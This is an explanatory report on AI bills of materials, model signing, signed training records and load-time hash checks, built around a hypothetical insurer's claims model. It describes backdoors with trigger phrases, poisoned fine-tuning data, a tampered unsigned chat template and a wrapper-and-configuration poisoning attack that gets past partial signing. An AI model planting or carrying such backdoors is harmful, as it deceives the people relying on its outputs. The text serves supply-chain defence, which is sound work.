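# Testing, Monitoring and Signed Provenance as Supplements to AI Bills of Materials

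## What a model inventory records and what it cannot establish

An AI bill of materials (AI-BOM), or inventory for short, is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets, software and services that make up an AI system. The idea came to software from manufacturing, where a bill of materials lists a product's parts. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the packages inside a program, the packages inside those packages, and so on. Buyers want such lists because most programs consist largely of other people's code, and one flawed library can be in thousands of products whose makers have forgotten it is there. AI systems have the same problem, and they also contain trained models, which nobody can read the way a programmer reads source code.

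An inventory is a set of statements, but it does not prove that they are true, that the files on a server are still the ones listed, or that a listed model is free of hidden malicious behaviour. Engineers have other techniques for that, including digital signatures, signed training records, file scanners, backdoor tests and monitoring in use, each of which supports a different claim.

### A model's route to a company server

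Suppose a developer, Alder Labs, trains and publishes a language model called Heron-8B. Training sets the model's weights, about eight billion numbers that determine what it does with any input. At two bytes each, they fill a file of about 16 gigabytes. Tessel, a small software firm, takes Heron-8B as its base model and trains it further on insurance letters. Tessel names the resulting fine-tune Heron-Claims.

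A hobbyist with the account name qmill then quantizes Heron-Claims, storing each weight in about four bits instead of sixteen so that the model can run on cheaper hardware. The new file is about a quarter of the size, and almost none of its bytes match the old file's. qmill posts it on a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where anyone can upload and download models, and an insurer, Marlow Mutual, downloads it. Finally, a contractor sells Marlow an adapter (commonly a LoRA), which is a small file of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour when loaded with it. This one makes replies follow Marlow's house style. Marlow's server loads both files and begins sorting claims.

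Alder Labs, Tessel, qmill and the contractor all influenced what that server does, and any of them could have planted a backdoor. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition, called the trigger. If the trigger were the name of one repair garage, the model would recommend payment on claims that mention the garage and work normally on all others. Marlow's ordinary testing would miss this unless a test claim named the garage.

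The defences repeatedly use two cryptographic tools, hashes and signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any byte of the file changes. A signature proves that the holder of a given key or identity vouched for a given hash. An attestation is a signed statement about a file, such as how someone built it or which tests it passed. A provenance record is an attestation of where a file came from and which steps produced it.

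Backdoor tests are less exact. A test's detection rate is the share of backdoored models it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean models it flags. A test with a 90 percent detection rate and a 5 percent false positive rate, run on 10 backdoored and 990 clean models, would flag about nine backdoored models and about fifty clean ones.

### The standard formats

*2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* describes an SBOM as "a nested inventory" of ingredients. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it with 17 partner agencies in July 2026. The entry for an ordinary library is short. For the Python library pandas, *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026) lists a name, a version (1.5.2), a component type, a hash, a licence and a package URL, a standard address that other tools can look up.

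Two formats carry most such lists: SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security community OWASP. As first designed, neither had a proper place for a model's training data or ancestry. An SPDX working group began working on this in 2021. According to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025), the group considered 103 candidate fields and kept 36, which went into SPDX 3.0 in April 2024 as an AI profile and a Dataset profile. The AI profile includes the model's type, training, evaluation metrics, known limitations and a safety risk assessment. The Dataset profile covers where the data came from, how it was collected and cleaned, and whether it contains personal information.

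The group made only five AI fields and six dataset fields compulsory because it put adoption ahead of completeness. It also postponed fields for configuration and deployment, which practitioners had asked for in interviews, because such facts are hard to capture. This leaves a gap for Marlow, because the postponed fields are the kind that would record which adapter the server loads with which weights.

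CycloneDX treats a model as a component, alongside libraries, and attaches a model card, a structured description of the model. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI ML BOM* covers declaring models, model cards, model parameters and datasets. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) extends the format with fields for the hash of the model file, the source of the training data and the quantization used at run time.

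Simplified, Marlow's entry for the file it downloaded might look like this:

| Field | Value | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | heron-claims-q4, 1.2 | qmill's choice |
| Producer | qmill | Account name on the hub |
| Identifier | pkg:huggingface/qmill/heron-claims-q4 | Address on the hub |
| Hash (SHA-256) | 9f2c…e41b | Computed from the file |
| Licence | Apache-2.0 | Copied from the model's page |
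| Ancestors | Heron-Claims 1.2 (Tessel), Heron-8B (Alder Labs) | qmill's statement |
| Training data | Insurance letters, 2019–2025 | Tessel's statement, copied by qmill |
| Quantization | 4-bit | qmill's statement |

Anyone who holds the file can recompute the hash and read the bit width. Marlow would most like to rely on the rows about ancestry and training data, but only statements from qmill and Tessel support them.

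### What official bodies asked for in 2026

On 12 May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, its first practical guidance on AI inventories. It lists about fifty elements, none of them compulsory, in seven clusters: the inventory document itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and performance indicators. The thirteen model elements include the producer, the hash, the training methods, the licence and a description that should cover lineage, meaning the earlier model that was fine-tuned. The group adds that an inventory "by itself is not sufficient" to secure a supply chain, and that organisations need to connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories.

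A month later, Allan Friedman, who had led the US government's work on SBOMs, and Nick Leiserson argued in *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo of the Institute for Security and Technology, that a voluntary list cannot serve as a minimum (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026). In practice, a buyer can hardly reject an inventory for failing a standard that nobody has to meet. They also argued that elements such as "security controls" are too open-ended for two organisations to fill in the same way.

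Friedman and Leiserson's draft has 21 fields, twelve for datasets and nine for models, and is meant as a starting point for an open process that would decide the minimum. They expect problems with several fields. Many of the largest commercial developers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets, so those fields will often be blank for the most widely used models. Friedman and Leiserson would keep the fields anyway and have suppliers record each gap as a known unknown.

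CISA's July document sets out 17 data fields for all software, including AI, but adds none specific to AI and refers readers to the G7 list. It lets authors leave out files that are not code, and its hash field applies to an "executable component artifact". A file of weights is arguably neither code nor executable, so a supplier could follow the CISA document without ever mentioning the model. The G7 list fixes this by giving the hash of the weights as an example. CISA also says that checking an inventory's accuracy and completeness is outside the document's scope.

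### How complete the inventories are

The largest measurement so far is *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* by Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026). They started with 2.9 million public models on Hugging Face, kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads, and ran an OWASP tool that builds a CycloneDX inventory from each model's page and files and scores it out of 100.

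The mean score was 54.3, which makes the inventories look better than they were, because every inventory earned 20 points for basic fields such as the format's name and version number. None scored below 46.6. The fields that identify a model were nearly always present, and 73 percent of inventories had a licence. Only 39 percent named any dataset, 17 percent mentioned technical limitations and 10 percent had a safety risk assessment. Almost all had a description, but it was more than placeholder text in only 211 cases (0.22 percent).

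The tool accounts for some of the missing information. Eleven fields, including intended use and information about training, were empty in all 97,940 inventories, probably because the generator failed to extract them rather than because no publisher had anything to write. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction logic may affect which fields appear. The study therefore measures what a buyer gets from automatic generation, which is a little different from what publishers know or have documented. In an industrial trial that Rajbahadur and colleagues describe, automatic collection filled 40 percent of the fields for third-party models.

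Many of the 269 inventories with the top score, 68.7, are for quantized copies of well-known models. This is directly relevant to Marlow because qmill uploaded the same sort of file. A re-uploader can copy good documentation along with the weights, so a high score is no evidence that the copy is faithful.

Ordinary software inventories have gaps too. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) cites a study in which only 7 percent of SBOM files contained every field on the US government's 2021 list. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared three popular SBOM generators and found that all three almost always supplied names, versions and identifiers, but none filled in the supplier. For models, knowing who made a component matters more than knowing its name.

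### Complete and still misleading

Marlow can misjudge a file even when every field in the inventory is filled. The entry may be false, the file may have changed since someone listed it, or the file may match its entry and still be harmful.

qmill's page names Heron-Claims as the ancestor, but that entry would be false if qmill had quantized some other model or altered the weights before uploading. The hash would still match, because it is computed from whatever qmill uploaded. The standard formats offer no way to catch this. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) points out that SPDX and CycloneDX create no cryptographic link between a model and the statements about it, and that model cards are self-reported. The error may also be innocent, since people reuse and abbreviate model names, as Friedman and Leiserson note.

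A signature on the inventory helps with a narrower problem. Radanliev and colleagues warn that an attacker could replace an unsigned list with a forged one unnoticed. If the list is signed, Marlow knows who issued it and that nobody has edited it since, but its statements may still be false. Better evidence has to come from a provenance record made by whoever carried out the step in question, or from comparing qmill's file with Tessel's.

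Suppose every entry was true when Marlow's engineer wrote it. In March, qmill replaces the file on the hub under the same name, and Marlow's server fetches the new one at its next restart. The listed hash reveals the swap only if someone hashes the new file and compares the two values, which model signing can automate. Sometimes there is no listed hash to compare, because the G7 guidance says an author without access to the model file should mark the value as unknown.

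A system can also change while every listed file stays the same. When Marlow adds the contractor's adapter, the model behaves differently even though the hash of its main weights is unchanged. CISA recommends a new inventory with each release, which would list the adapter. But modern systems also draw on outside data and tools while they run, and Friedman and Leiserson concede that no inventory can capture the state of such a system at a given moment.

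In the last and hardest case, somebody slips a few hundred doctored letters favourable to the garage into Tessel's training data. Tessel trains in good faith and publishes an honest description, qmill quantizes the model faithfully, and Marlow lists the file correctly. Every row in the table is true and every hash matches, but the model still approves the garage's claims. More signatures would not help, because none of the records is false. Safronov and colleagues, whose framework signs datasets, code and weights throughout, also concede that "trusted" in their sense does not mean secure. To learn anything about this case, Marlow has to examine the model itself, by running it or inspecting its weights, and either method can miss a poisoned model or flag a clean one.

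### Why vulnerability matching does little for weights

Security teams mostly use SBOMs to check software for known flaws. When someone reports a flaw in a library, a public catalogue lists it under a number (a CVE, for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) with the affected versions. A scanner reads the library's identifier and version from the inventory, searches the catalogue and raises an alert if it finds a match. Radanliev and colleagues automated this for the software behind a model that predicts cancer outcomes, using two public databases, and reported 96.2 percent precision for the matches.

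The lookup works because everyone who installs the same release of a library gets the same code. A flaw found in one copy is therefore in every copy, and the usual fix is a newer version. Marlow can check its Python packages and the program that serves the model this way.

This arrangement fails for model weights in several ways. According to Safronov and colleagues, vulnerability references in SPDX and CycloneDX stop at individual files, packages or components and do not follow a model through training and reuse. Even with a catalogue of bad models, matching by hash would miss any copy in another form. qmill's file has its own hash, and a second hobbyist who quantized Heron-Claims with different settings would produce a file with another. Both copies could contain the backdoor while the catalogue listed only Tessel's original. Version numbers are not much better, since not every developer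 uses them consistently.

The catalogue would also have few entries. Programmers can read a library's code and find its mistakes, and many do. A model's backdoor is deliberately hidden in billions of weights that no reviewer can read. A scan without matches never proves a library safe, but for a widely used library it reflects years of scrutiny by other people, whereas a fine-tuned model with a few hundred downloads may have had none.

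### What inventories are good for

Suppose a researcher finds the garage backdoor in Heron-Claims and publishes it. If Marlow has filled in the ancestry row, it can search its inventories for "Heron-Claims" and know the same day which servers to switch off. Without that row, Marlow's staff would have to remember that a file descends from Tessel's model, even if they had since renamed it. CISA lists faster response as a main benefit of SBOMs, and the French agency ANSSI makes the same case for AI in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026). But this benefit depends on knowing a model's lineage, which is among the things suppliers most often withhold.

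The other techniques also need an inventory. Before Marlow can test whether qmill's file descends from its claimed original, someone must state what that original is. A recomputed hash is useful only if there is a listed hash to compare it with, and a backdoor test result is worth keeping only if it identifies the exact file tested.

An inventory also has a legal use. Friedman and Leiserson observe that a product's deviation from its bill of materials can be a breach of contract on its face. Marlow has a contract with the contractor who sold it the adapter, though not with qmill, a stranger on a hub. If the contractor has put a false statement in an inventory, Marlow has something in writing to enforce.

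## Signatures on model files

The hash in Marlow's inventory identifies a file, and a signature also identifies who vouches for it. If Tessel signs Heron-Claims and Marlow checks the signature, Marlow learns that the bytes on its disk are the ones signed under Tessel's identity. The route the file took no longer matters, because anyone who altered it on the way would also have had to forge the signature.

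### What the claim leaves out

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), sorts signed statements about models by their content. An integrity claim ties a model to a hash. A provenance claim adds the process and inputs that produced the model, and a property claim might give the model's score on a test. A plain signature on model files is only an integrity claim.

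All these statements end with the words "as attested by identity A", and CoSAI advises buyers to start with that identity. Marlow should decide whether it trusts Tessel before checking the signature. The cryptographic check cannot show whether Tessel is honest or careful. If a signed statement later proves false, Marlow can stop trusting Tessel.

Signing does not inherently guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, as CoSAI concedes. Google (2025) went too far when it announced a signing library for models and wrote that signing "guarantees that each model user can trust the model" as long as nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. In the case of the doctored insurance letters, Tessel's computers worked as intended and the model still favoured the garage. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) also cites an intern who sabotaged models inside ByteDance. A company that signed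 its weights after such sabotage would be vouching for a damaged model.

### From a folder of files to a signature

A published model is a folder containing the weights, which may fill several files, and usually a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model reads. If Tessel signed each file separately, an attacker could combine the weights of one release with the configuration of another, and every signature would still be valid.

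The OpenSSF Model Signing specification (OMS) therefore puts one signature over the whole collection. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, presented the format in June 2025 for the Open Source Security Foundation, after work by Google, NVIDIA, the security firm HiddenLayer and others. For Heron-Claims, the procedure would run as follows:

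1. Tessel's signing program hashes every file in the folder, usually with an algorithm called SHA-256. It can hash several files at once.
2. The program writes a manifest, a list that pairs each file's path with its hash. It can also compute a single root hash for the whole list, which an inventory can then cite.
3. Tessel signs the manifest with a private key, or with a short-lived identity from a service called Sigstore.
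4. The program saves the manifest, the signature and the material needed to check them in a separate file. The model's own files stay as they were.
5. If Tessel used Sigstore, the signature also goes into a public log.
6. Marlow's program checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files on its own disk and compares each result with the listed value.

Marlow should accept the model only if the signature is valid, comes from the expected identity, and every listed file has the listed hash.

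The options in step 3 carry different risks. If Tessel uses a long-lived key, anyone who steals it can sign malicious models as Tessel until Tessel finds out and warns its users. A certificate, in which an authority vouches that the key belongs to Tessel, helps users recognise the key but doesn't protect it from theft.

Sigstore removes the need for a long-lived signing key. The developer or the training job logs in through an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new key to that account for just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore then adds the signature and certificate to a transparency log, a public record of signing events. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the log is meant to prevent a rogue employee from quietly releasing a model in the company's name. This works only if somebody at the company watches the log. Proof of the log entry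 is distributed with the model, so Marlow can still check the signature years after the certificate has expired.

### One changed byte and one unlisted file

Suppose Tessel signs a folder of three files, and someone who controls a download mirror changes one byte of the weights.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash on Marlow's disk | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| model.safetensors | 71be…09d4 | c83a…5f16 | No |
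| config.json | 2d90…ab37 | 2d90…ab37 | Yes |
| tokenizer.json | e6f4…1c82 | e6f4…1c82 | Yes |

The weights no longer match the manifest, so verification fails. The attacker cannot fix this by editing the manifest, because Tessel's signature would then be invalid. Marlow cannot tell whether an attack or a faulty download caused the failure, but it should not load the file in either case.

Now suppose the folder also holds a fourth file, chat_template.jinja, which arranges the instructions and the customer's letter into the text the model reads. Tessel's signing job skipped it. The attacker leaves the three listed files alone and adds a line to the template stating that claims from one garage are already approved. The signature is still valid and all three hashes match.

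Whether Marlow notices depends on how its program treats files that the manifest does not list. A strict program rejects any folder that contains them. IBM, which signs its Granite models, tells users to make sure before checking that no files have been added, removed or modified. CoSAI suggests that model hubs could reject uploads with unlisted files. But CoSAI also sees an advantage in letting users check only the files they need, and the Sigstore documentation includes an example that leaves README.md out of the signature. Excluding a README is harmless, but excluding a template is dangerous because the check would not detect changes to it. If Marlow's application loads its template from another folder, even the strictest check of this one will miss the change.

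### Signing only the weights

Templates belong to a larger layer of text and code around a model. This layer also includes the wrapper, which is the program that builds the prompt and tidies up the reply, and the configuration files that hold the wrapper's settings. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) built an attack using only these parts, without changing the model's weights.

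The attacker hides a marker in the wrapper and stores two values in a configuration file. One is a keyed hash of the marker, which nobody can compute without the attacker's secret key. The other is an ordinary hash of the wrapper, taken after removing comments and extra spaces. When the system runs, the wrapper recomputes both values, and if both match the stored ones, it changes the model's reply. An inspector who opens only the configuration file finds two meaningless strings, and has to read both files to see the attack.

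Arif and colleagues tried this on fifteen language and vision-language models, with harmless changes such as an added banner. The condition worked every time, as expected, since it is a few lines of ordinary code that do not depend on the model. On the five most recent models, the altered reply got through in 91 to 100 percent of cases without defences, and in 75 to 82 percent when the weights and packages were signed but the wrapper and configuration were not.

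That drop is odd, because a signature on the weights does not affect the wrapper. Arif and colleagues attribute success rates below 100 percent to the way programs display, parse or filter the output, and they classify partial signing as a defence that does not block the attack. They argue that signing the whole bundle would block the attack by construction if somebody checks the signature when the model runs, because an edited wrapper would no longer match the manifest.

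The attack works only if the secret key is present on the victim's system when the wrapper runs, and someone who only uploads files to a hub would struggle to put it there. A cruder version with a readable condition needs no key but is easier to spot.

Full signing protects Marlow from someone who edits Tessel's wrapper after Tessel has signed it, but not from a malicious signer. If the contractor who sold Marlow the adapter also supplied a malicious wrapper and signed both, the signatures would be valid. Marlow should still insist that manifests cover everything that shapes a reply, including templates, settings, wrapper code and adapters, so that it knows whom to hold responsible for each file.

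### Who signs and who checks

A publisher can sign a model with one command, and some large publishers now do so routinely. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all its own models in the NGC catalogue since March 2025. Each has a "Signed" badge on its page.

To check a model rather than rely on its badge, a user has to install the signing tool, download the model and its signature, fetch NVIDIA's certificate and run a verification command. Users who follow NVIDIA's instructions get the certificate from the NGC site, so someone who took over that site could replace the model, signature and certificate together. Only users who had kept an earlier copy of the certificate would notice.

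NVIDIA signs its models just before publication. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible, ideally when training ends, because an insider could alter the weights between training and release. It also considers a second signature at publication useful, because it would show that the model went through the company's normal release process.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment with Google's model hub Kaggle in which authors did not have to sign models themselves. In the prototype, the hub signs each model during upload with the uploader's hub account as the identity, then checks the signature and displays the result. This is convenient, but the signature shows only that this account uploaded these files. qmill's copy of Heron-Claims would also get a valid signature.

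Marlow found its file on Hugging Face. OpenSSF gave NGC and Kaggle as examples of hubs that had integrated the format, whereas Sigstore mentioned Hugging Face only as a place where developers could integrate it. A publisher can still upload a signature to Hugging Face alongside the model, since a signature is just another file, but users have to find and check it themselves.

CoSAI describes three levels of maturity for signing. At level 1, a signature ties a model's files to an identity, as NVIDIA's does. At level 2, signatures also link a model to the models and other components it depends on. At level 3, signed statements describe how a publisher trained and tested the model, and automatic rules based on those statements determine what may run.

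Level 1 gives Marlow little help with the file it actually has. Tessel's signature cannot match qmill's quantized copy, so Marlow needs other evidence that the copy was made from Tessel's original.

### Where a server can check the bytes

A signature protects Marlow only if something checks it before the model runs. In July, *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) reported that this check is still a manual step in practice. Kliukovkin studied KServe, a widely used open-source platform for running models on Kubernetes, the standard system for managing programs across a group of servers.

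Kubernetes can apply an admission check, a rule that decides whether a model may be deployed, before it starts anything. For ordinary programs this works well. The program comes packed in a container image, the request gives the image's hash, the check approves that hash, and the system fetches exactly that image. Models often arrive by another route. KServe can deliver them in four ways:

| How the model arrives | What fetches it | Can an admission check tie its approval to the bytes? |
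|---|---|---|
| In a container image that runs beside the model server | Container runtime | Yes |
| In a container image mounted as a read-only volume | Kubernetes | Yes |
| In a container image that KServe unpacks at start-up | KServe's download program | No |
| As loose files from cloud storage or Hugging Face | KServe's download program | No |

The "yes" rows assume that the request identifies the image by its hash. Existing checking tools also need custom configuration to read the reference to a mounted volume. In the "no" rows, Kubernetes approves the request before KServe downloads the model. The address may lead to a different file by the time of the download, and no admission check inspects the downloaded bytes. Marlow's server, which fetched qmill's replacement file at a restart, used the last of these routes.

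Kliukovkin proposed that KServe's download program check the model files, since it handles every byte on both unprotected routes. His initial design covers loose files and defers support for images that KServe unpacks. An operator could supply the expected hash in advance (pinning) or require an OMS signature from a named identity. If the check failed, the model would not start. A missing signature would also stop it from starting, because an attacker who controlled the storage could otherwise delete the signature. A milder setting would start the model anyway and raise a warning, but Kliukovkin cautions operators not to mistake this setting for a security control.

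The obvious objection is delay. Kliukovkin timed downloads with and without hashing, using files as large as the weights of models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters:

| | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Download only | 190.3 s | 2,220.4 s |
| Hash during download | 190.4 s (+0.05%) | 2,219.8 s (under 0.1% difference) |
| Hash in a separate pass afterwards | 203.6 s (+7.0%) | 3,406.8 s (+53.4%) |

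Hashing a file during the download adds almost no time because a single processor core can hash data faster than it arrives. Hashing it in a separate pass requires reading the file again. The test machine had 32 GB of memory, so it could keep much of the smaller file in memory but had to read the larger one from disk again.

The time a separate hashing pass adds depends on the disk. The disk in this test was limited to about 131 megabytes a second. Reading 140 GB at that rate would take about 18 minutes, close to the 20 minutes that the separate pass added. With a much faster disk and network, hashing during the download might also add time. Kliukovkin measured only the hashing, not the signature check, which may involve contacting Sigstore's servers.

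He acknowledges gaps in the design. A simple signature check would accept any file that Tessel ever signed, so an attacker could restore version 1.1 of Heron-Claims, with a flaw that Tessel fixed in 1.2. The rule therefore has to name the model as well as the signer, and the version where possible. KServe would also check the files only at start-up, so another program with write access to the same storage could alter them afterwards.

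In July 2026 the KServe community was reviewing the proposed checking design but had not adopted it. The project had accepted Kliukovkin's code for mounting images as volumes, which gives operators one of the checkable routes. With that route, starting another copy of a 140 GB model took 11.7 seconds on a machine that already held the image, compared with about 41 minutes with a fresh download from cloud storage. But the first start took about twice as long as a plain download.

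### Hashing very large models

Hashing during the download checks a model only when it arrives. An operator worried about later tampering will want to check again each time the model loads, when the hashing may no longer overlap with a slow download. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) puts the hashing time for a 100 GB model at several minutes on an ordinary processor.

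Conventional hashing with SHA-256 is slow because each block of a file can be processed only after the previous one is finished. A graphics processor (GPU), which runs thousands of small calculations at once, does little to speed this up. Sentry, a system by Gan and Ghodsi, uses a Merkle tree instead. It splits the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes them in parallel. It then hashes the results in pairs and repeats this until one value is left. A change to any block changes that final value.

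Their fastest design was between 11 and 269 times as fast as hashing on the main processor, with the highest figure coming from the SHA3 algorithm. With SHA-256, which modern processors have dedicated instructions for, it was at most about 30 times as fast. The largest model they tested was GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion parameters, a fifth as many as Heron-8B.

Spoczynski and Melara, at Intel Labs, target models larger than 100 GB and describe a reduction from minutes to seconds. This is plausible as far as the hardware goes, since they put the connection between main memory and the GPU at 32 GB a second, and moving 100 GB at that speed takes at least about three seconds. The best GPUs they consider hold 48 to 80 GB, so a larger model has to be processed in chunks or spread over several GPUs.

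They also hash the weights on the GPU for security. When the main processor checks a model and then copies it to the GPU, an attacker with access to memory can change it between the two steps. Hashing the weights on the GPU reduces that opportunity. Their design needs a trusted execution environment (TEE) to prove to an outsider that nobody tampered with the check. A TEE is hardware that isolates a computation and signs a statement of which program ran. The version that extends this protection to the GPU relies on an Intel technology that they describe as forthcoming.

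For a company like Marlow, which downloads a model occasionally and runs it for weeks, hashing during the download is probably enough. GPU hashing makes more sense for an operator who loads large models many times a day from fast local storage. That operator should also record how it computed the hash, because the root of a Merkle tree differs from the ordinary SHA-256 hash of the same file.

### Lookalike and re-registered names

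An impostor can avoid forging Tessel's signature by using a similar name. Suppose somebody opens a hub account called tesse1, with the digit 1 in place of the last letter, and uploads a backdoored Heron-Claims signed as tesse1. Every hash matches and the signature is valid. Marlow is safe only if it sets its program to accept only signatures from tessel.

To check a Sigstore signature with the OMS tool, Marlow has to enter the signer's expected identity and the service that verifies it. IBM, for instance, tells Granite users to expect Granite.Preview@ibm.com. If Marlow's engineer copies the expected identity from the impostor's own page, the check will pass. Marlow has to get the identity from a source the impostor does not control, such as a contract or Tessel's website.

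Signing at upload establishes which account a model came from, and a hub can restrict who may sign for an organisation. OpenSSF wrote of the Kaggle experiment that users no longer need to guess whether a model came from "Meta" or from a spoofed account, but they still have to know which account is Meta's. A producer that signs everything protects only users who know that it does and who reject unsigned models, although CoSAI argues that nobody can then pass off a model as that producer's own.

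Re-registered names are harder to catch because the name is correct. Suppose Tessel closes down and deletes its hub account, and the hub releases the name. A stranger could then register it and upload a new Heron-Claims at the old address, and Marlow's server would fetch it at the next restart. If Tessel had signed with its own private key, the stranger could not produce a matching signature and the check would fail.

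If the signing identity was the hub account, as in the Kaggle prototype, and the hub's identity service certifies only the account name, the stranger's signature will look like Tessel's. Marlow's program could tell the two apart by checking a permanent account number that the hub never reuses, if the service certified one.

Email identities have a similar weakness, since whoever buys a company's lapsed domain can receive its mail. Carlini and colleagues, cited by Gan and Ghodsi, found an equivalent problem with training data. They showed that an attacker could buy an expired domain and change the dataset files that people still downloaded from it. A transparency log would record the stranger's new signature, but Tessel's former staff, who would recognise it as false, no longer have a reason to check the log.

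Pinning the hash protects Marlow against a later swap in both cases. Once Marlow has approved a file, its server rejects any other, regardless of the account name or signer. However, somebody has to approve every legitimate update. Pinning also cannot help with the first download, when Marlow has no approved copy for comparison and still has to decide whose file to accept.

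## Signed records of how a model was trained

Marlow learns from Tessel's signature who vouches for Heron-Claims, but not how Tessel made it. The signer of a training record makes a more specific claim, that a particular process run on particular inputs produced the model. Marlow could use such a record to confirm that Tessel started from Alder Labs' weights and to find out which collection of letters Tessel used. The record's value depends on who wrote it and how much of the training they could observe.

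### What a training record contains

Many of these records use in-toto, an open framework for signed statements about the steps in a software supply chain. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a statement has three main parts. The subject lists the files the statement covers, the predicate type identifies the kind of statement, and the predicate holds the content. Software matches files to the subject by hash alone, so a statement about Tessel's weights still applies if Marlow renames the file.

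For the content, developers can use a format from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a standard that grew out of Google's internal controls. SLSA covers software builds, in which a build system turns source code into a program. In 2023 Google proposed treating a training run as a build too, with the model as the finished package. A simplified record of Tessel's run might look like this:

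| Field | Example value | How Marlow uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | model.safetensors, hash 71be…09d4 | Compares it with the hash of Tessel's file |
| Build type | Tessel fine-tuning workflow, version 3 | Looks up what the steps were |
| External parameters | Dataset name, three passes over the data, learning rate | Checks each value against what it expects |
| Resolved dependencies | Hashes of Heron-8B, the dataset and the training code | Searches for inputs later found to be bad |
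| Builder | Name of the training service | Decides whether to trust the service |
| Start and finish | 3 June 09:12 to 4 June 02:40 | Matches the run to logs if something goes wrong |

Tessel chooses the external parameters, so SLSA treats them as untrusted and requires buyers to check them. Marlow has to trust the builder for everything else. The builder is the service that ran the job and wrote the record, including its hardware and staff. The dependency list is the weak point because SLSA requires only "best effort" completeness, even at the highest level. A training script could download another thousand letters halfway through, and the list might omit them even though they may matter more for a model than anything else in the record.

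SLSA's *Build* track has four levels, of which level 0 requires nothing:

| Level | Requirement | What an attacker would need to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record exists | Write a false one, which is trivial |
| 2 | A hosted platform writes and signs the record | Attack the platform or the running job, which may be easy |
| 3 | The platform also isolates jobs from each other and keeps the signing key out of their reach | Exploit a vulnerability that is beyond most adversaries |

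If Tessel trains on its own workstation and writes the record itself, it reaches level 1. Level 3 is hard to reach for anyone training a large model. Google's white paper *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* explains that training is often a series of improvised steps across several systems, on specialised hardware that is difficult to isolate. Because restarting a run is expensive, many training tools also let engineers add data or code partway through, and these inputs can be missing from the record.

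Adoption of signed training records is low. According to the abstract of a talk on the programme of an October conference held by OpenSSF (2026), AI models "remain outside established provenance frameworks", including SLSA and in-toto. Buyers who want to require these records therefore have to allow for models that lack them. For example, the release gate in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) verifies training records only "when present".

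### A platform that writes the inventory

One way to stop developers from misreporting their own training is to have somebody else write the report. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, built a training platform at Ghent University that produces a signed inventory for every job. They assume that the developer may be dishonest and that the platform is not. A job runs as follows:

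1. The developer uploads a dataset, a model to train and the settings. The interface offers no way to run other code on the platform's machines.
2. A worker machine trains the model in an isolated container, using a workflow that the platform's operators have approved.
3. The worker records the settings, the software environment, the use of computing resources and the results.
4. It hashes all the inputs and outputs and lists the hashes in a signed in-toto record.
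5. It writes an inventory in CycloneDX format that refers to this record, and signs that too.

Anyone can then submit the inventory to the platform for checking, or ask it to hash the stored files again and look for changes.

The ban on outside code in step 1 makes the record believable, because a developer who could run code on the worker could falsify the record. The ban also makes the platform useless to Tessel for now. The prototype accepts no custom scripts and handles only classification and regression on tables and images, using Google's TensorFlow software. Vandendriessche and colleagues present it as a reference design, not a ready-to-use service.

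Producing the inventory took about 0.4 seconds whether the job lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. These were short jobs on one machine with a consumer graphics card. Producing the inventory should take longer for larger files, since the worker has to hash them, but hashing takes seconds or minutes, compared with hours for fine-tuning a large model.

The platform records only the training step, not who collected the letters, how they were cleaned before the upload, or where the uploaded model came from. It checks that a dataset has a valid structure, but Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that poisoned data with a valid structure will pass. An attacker who broke out of the container could corrupt the process. One key signs every record, so anyone who stole it could forge a record for any model.

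Marlow also has to trust whoever operates the platform. If Tessel ran it, Marlow would again have to take Tessel's word. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a platform.

### How trusted hardware signs a statement

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is meant to spare Marlow from having to trust the operator. When the environment starts, the processor computes hashes, called measurements, of the software loaded into it. The running program can then request a statement from the processor containing the measurements and a short value that the program supplies, such as the hash of a finished model. The processor signs the statement with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. Marlow checks the certificate and compares the measurements with those of the training program it expected.

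A valid statement is evidence that a particular program ran on a genuine chip. The program may still have errors or have read bad data. Anything the program loads after the measurement, such as a script on a disk, is missing from the statement unless the program hashes it too.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) used TEEs to record a model's whole life cycle, from data preparation to deployment. Its threat model is wider than AIBoMGen's, since the cloud provider, the model hub and the developer may all be malicious. It assumes that the hardware, the verifiers and the log's operator can be trusted.

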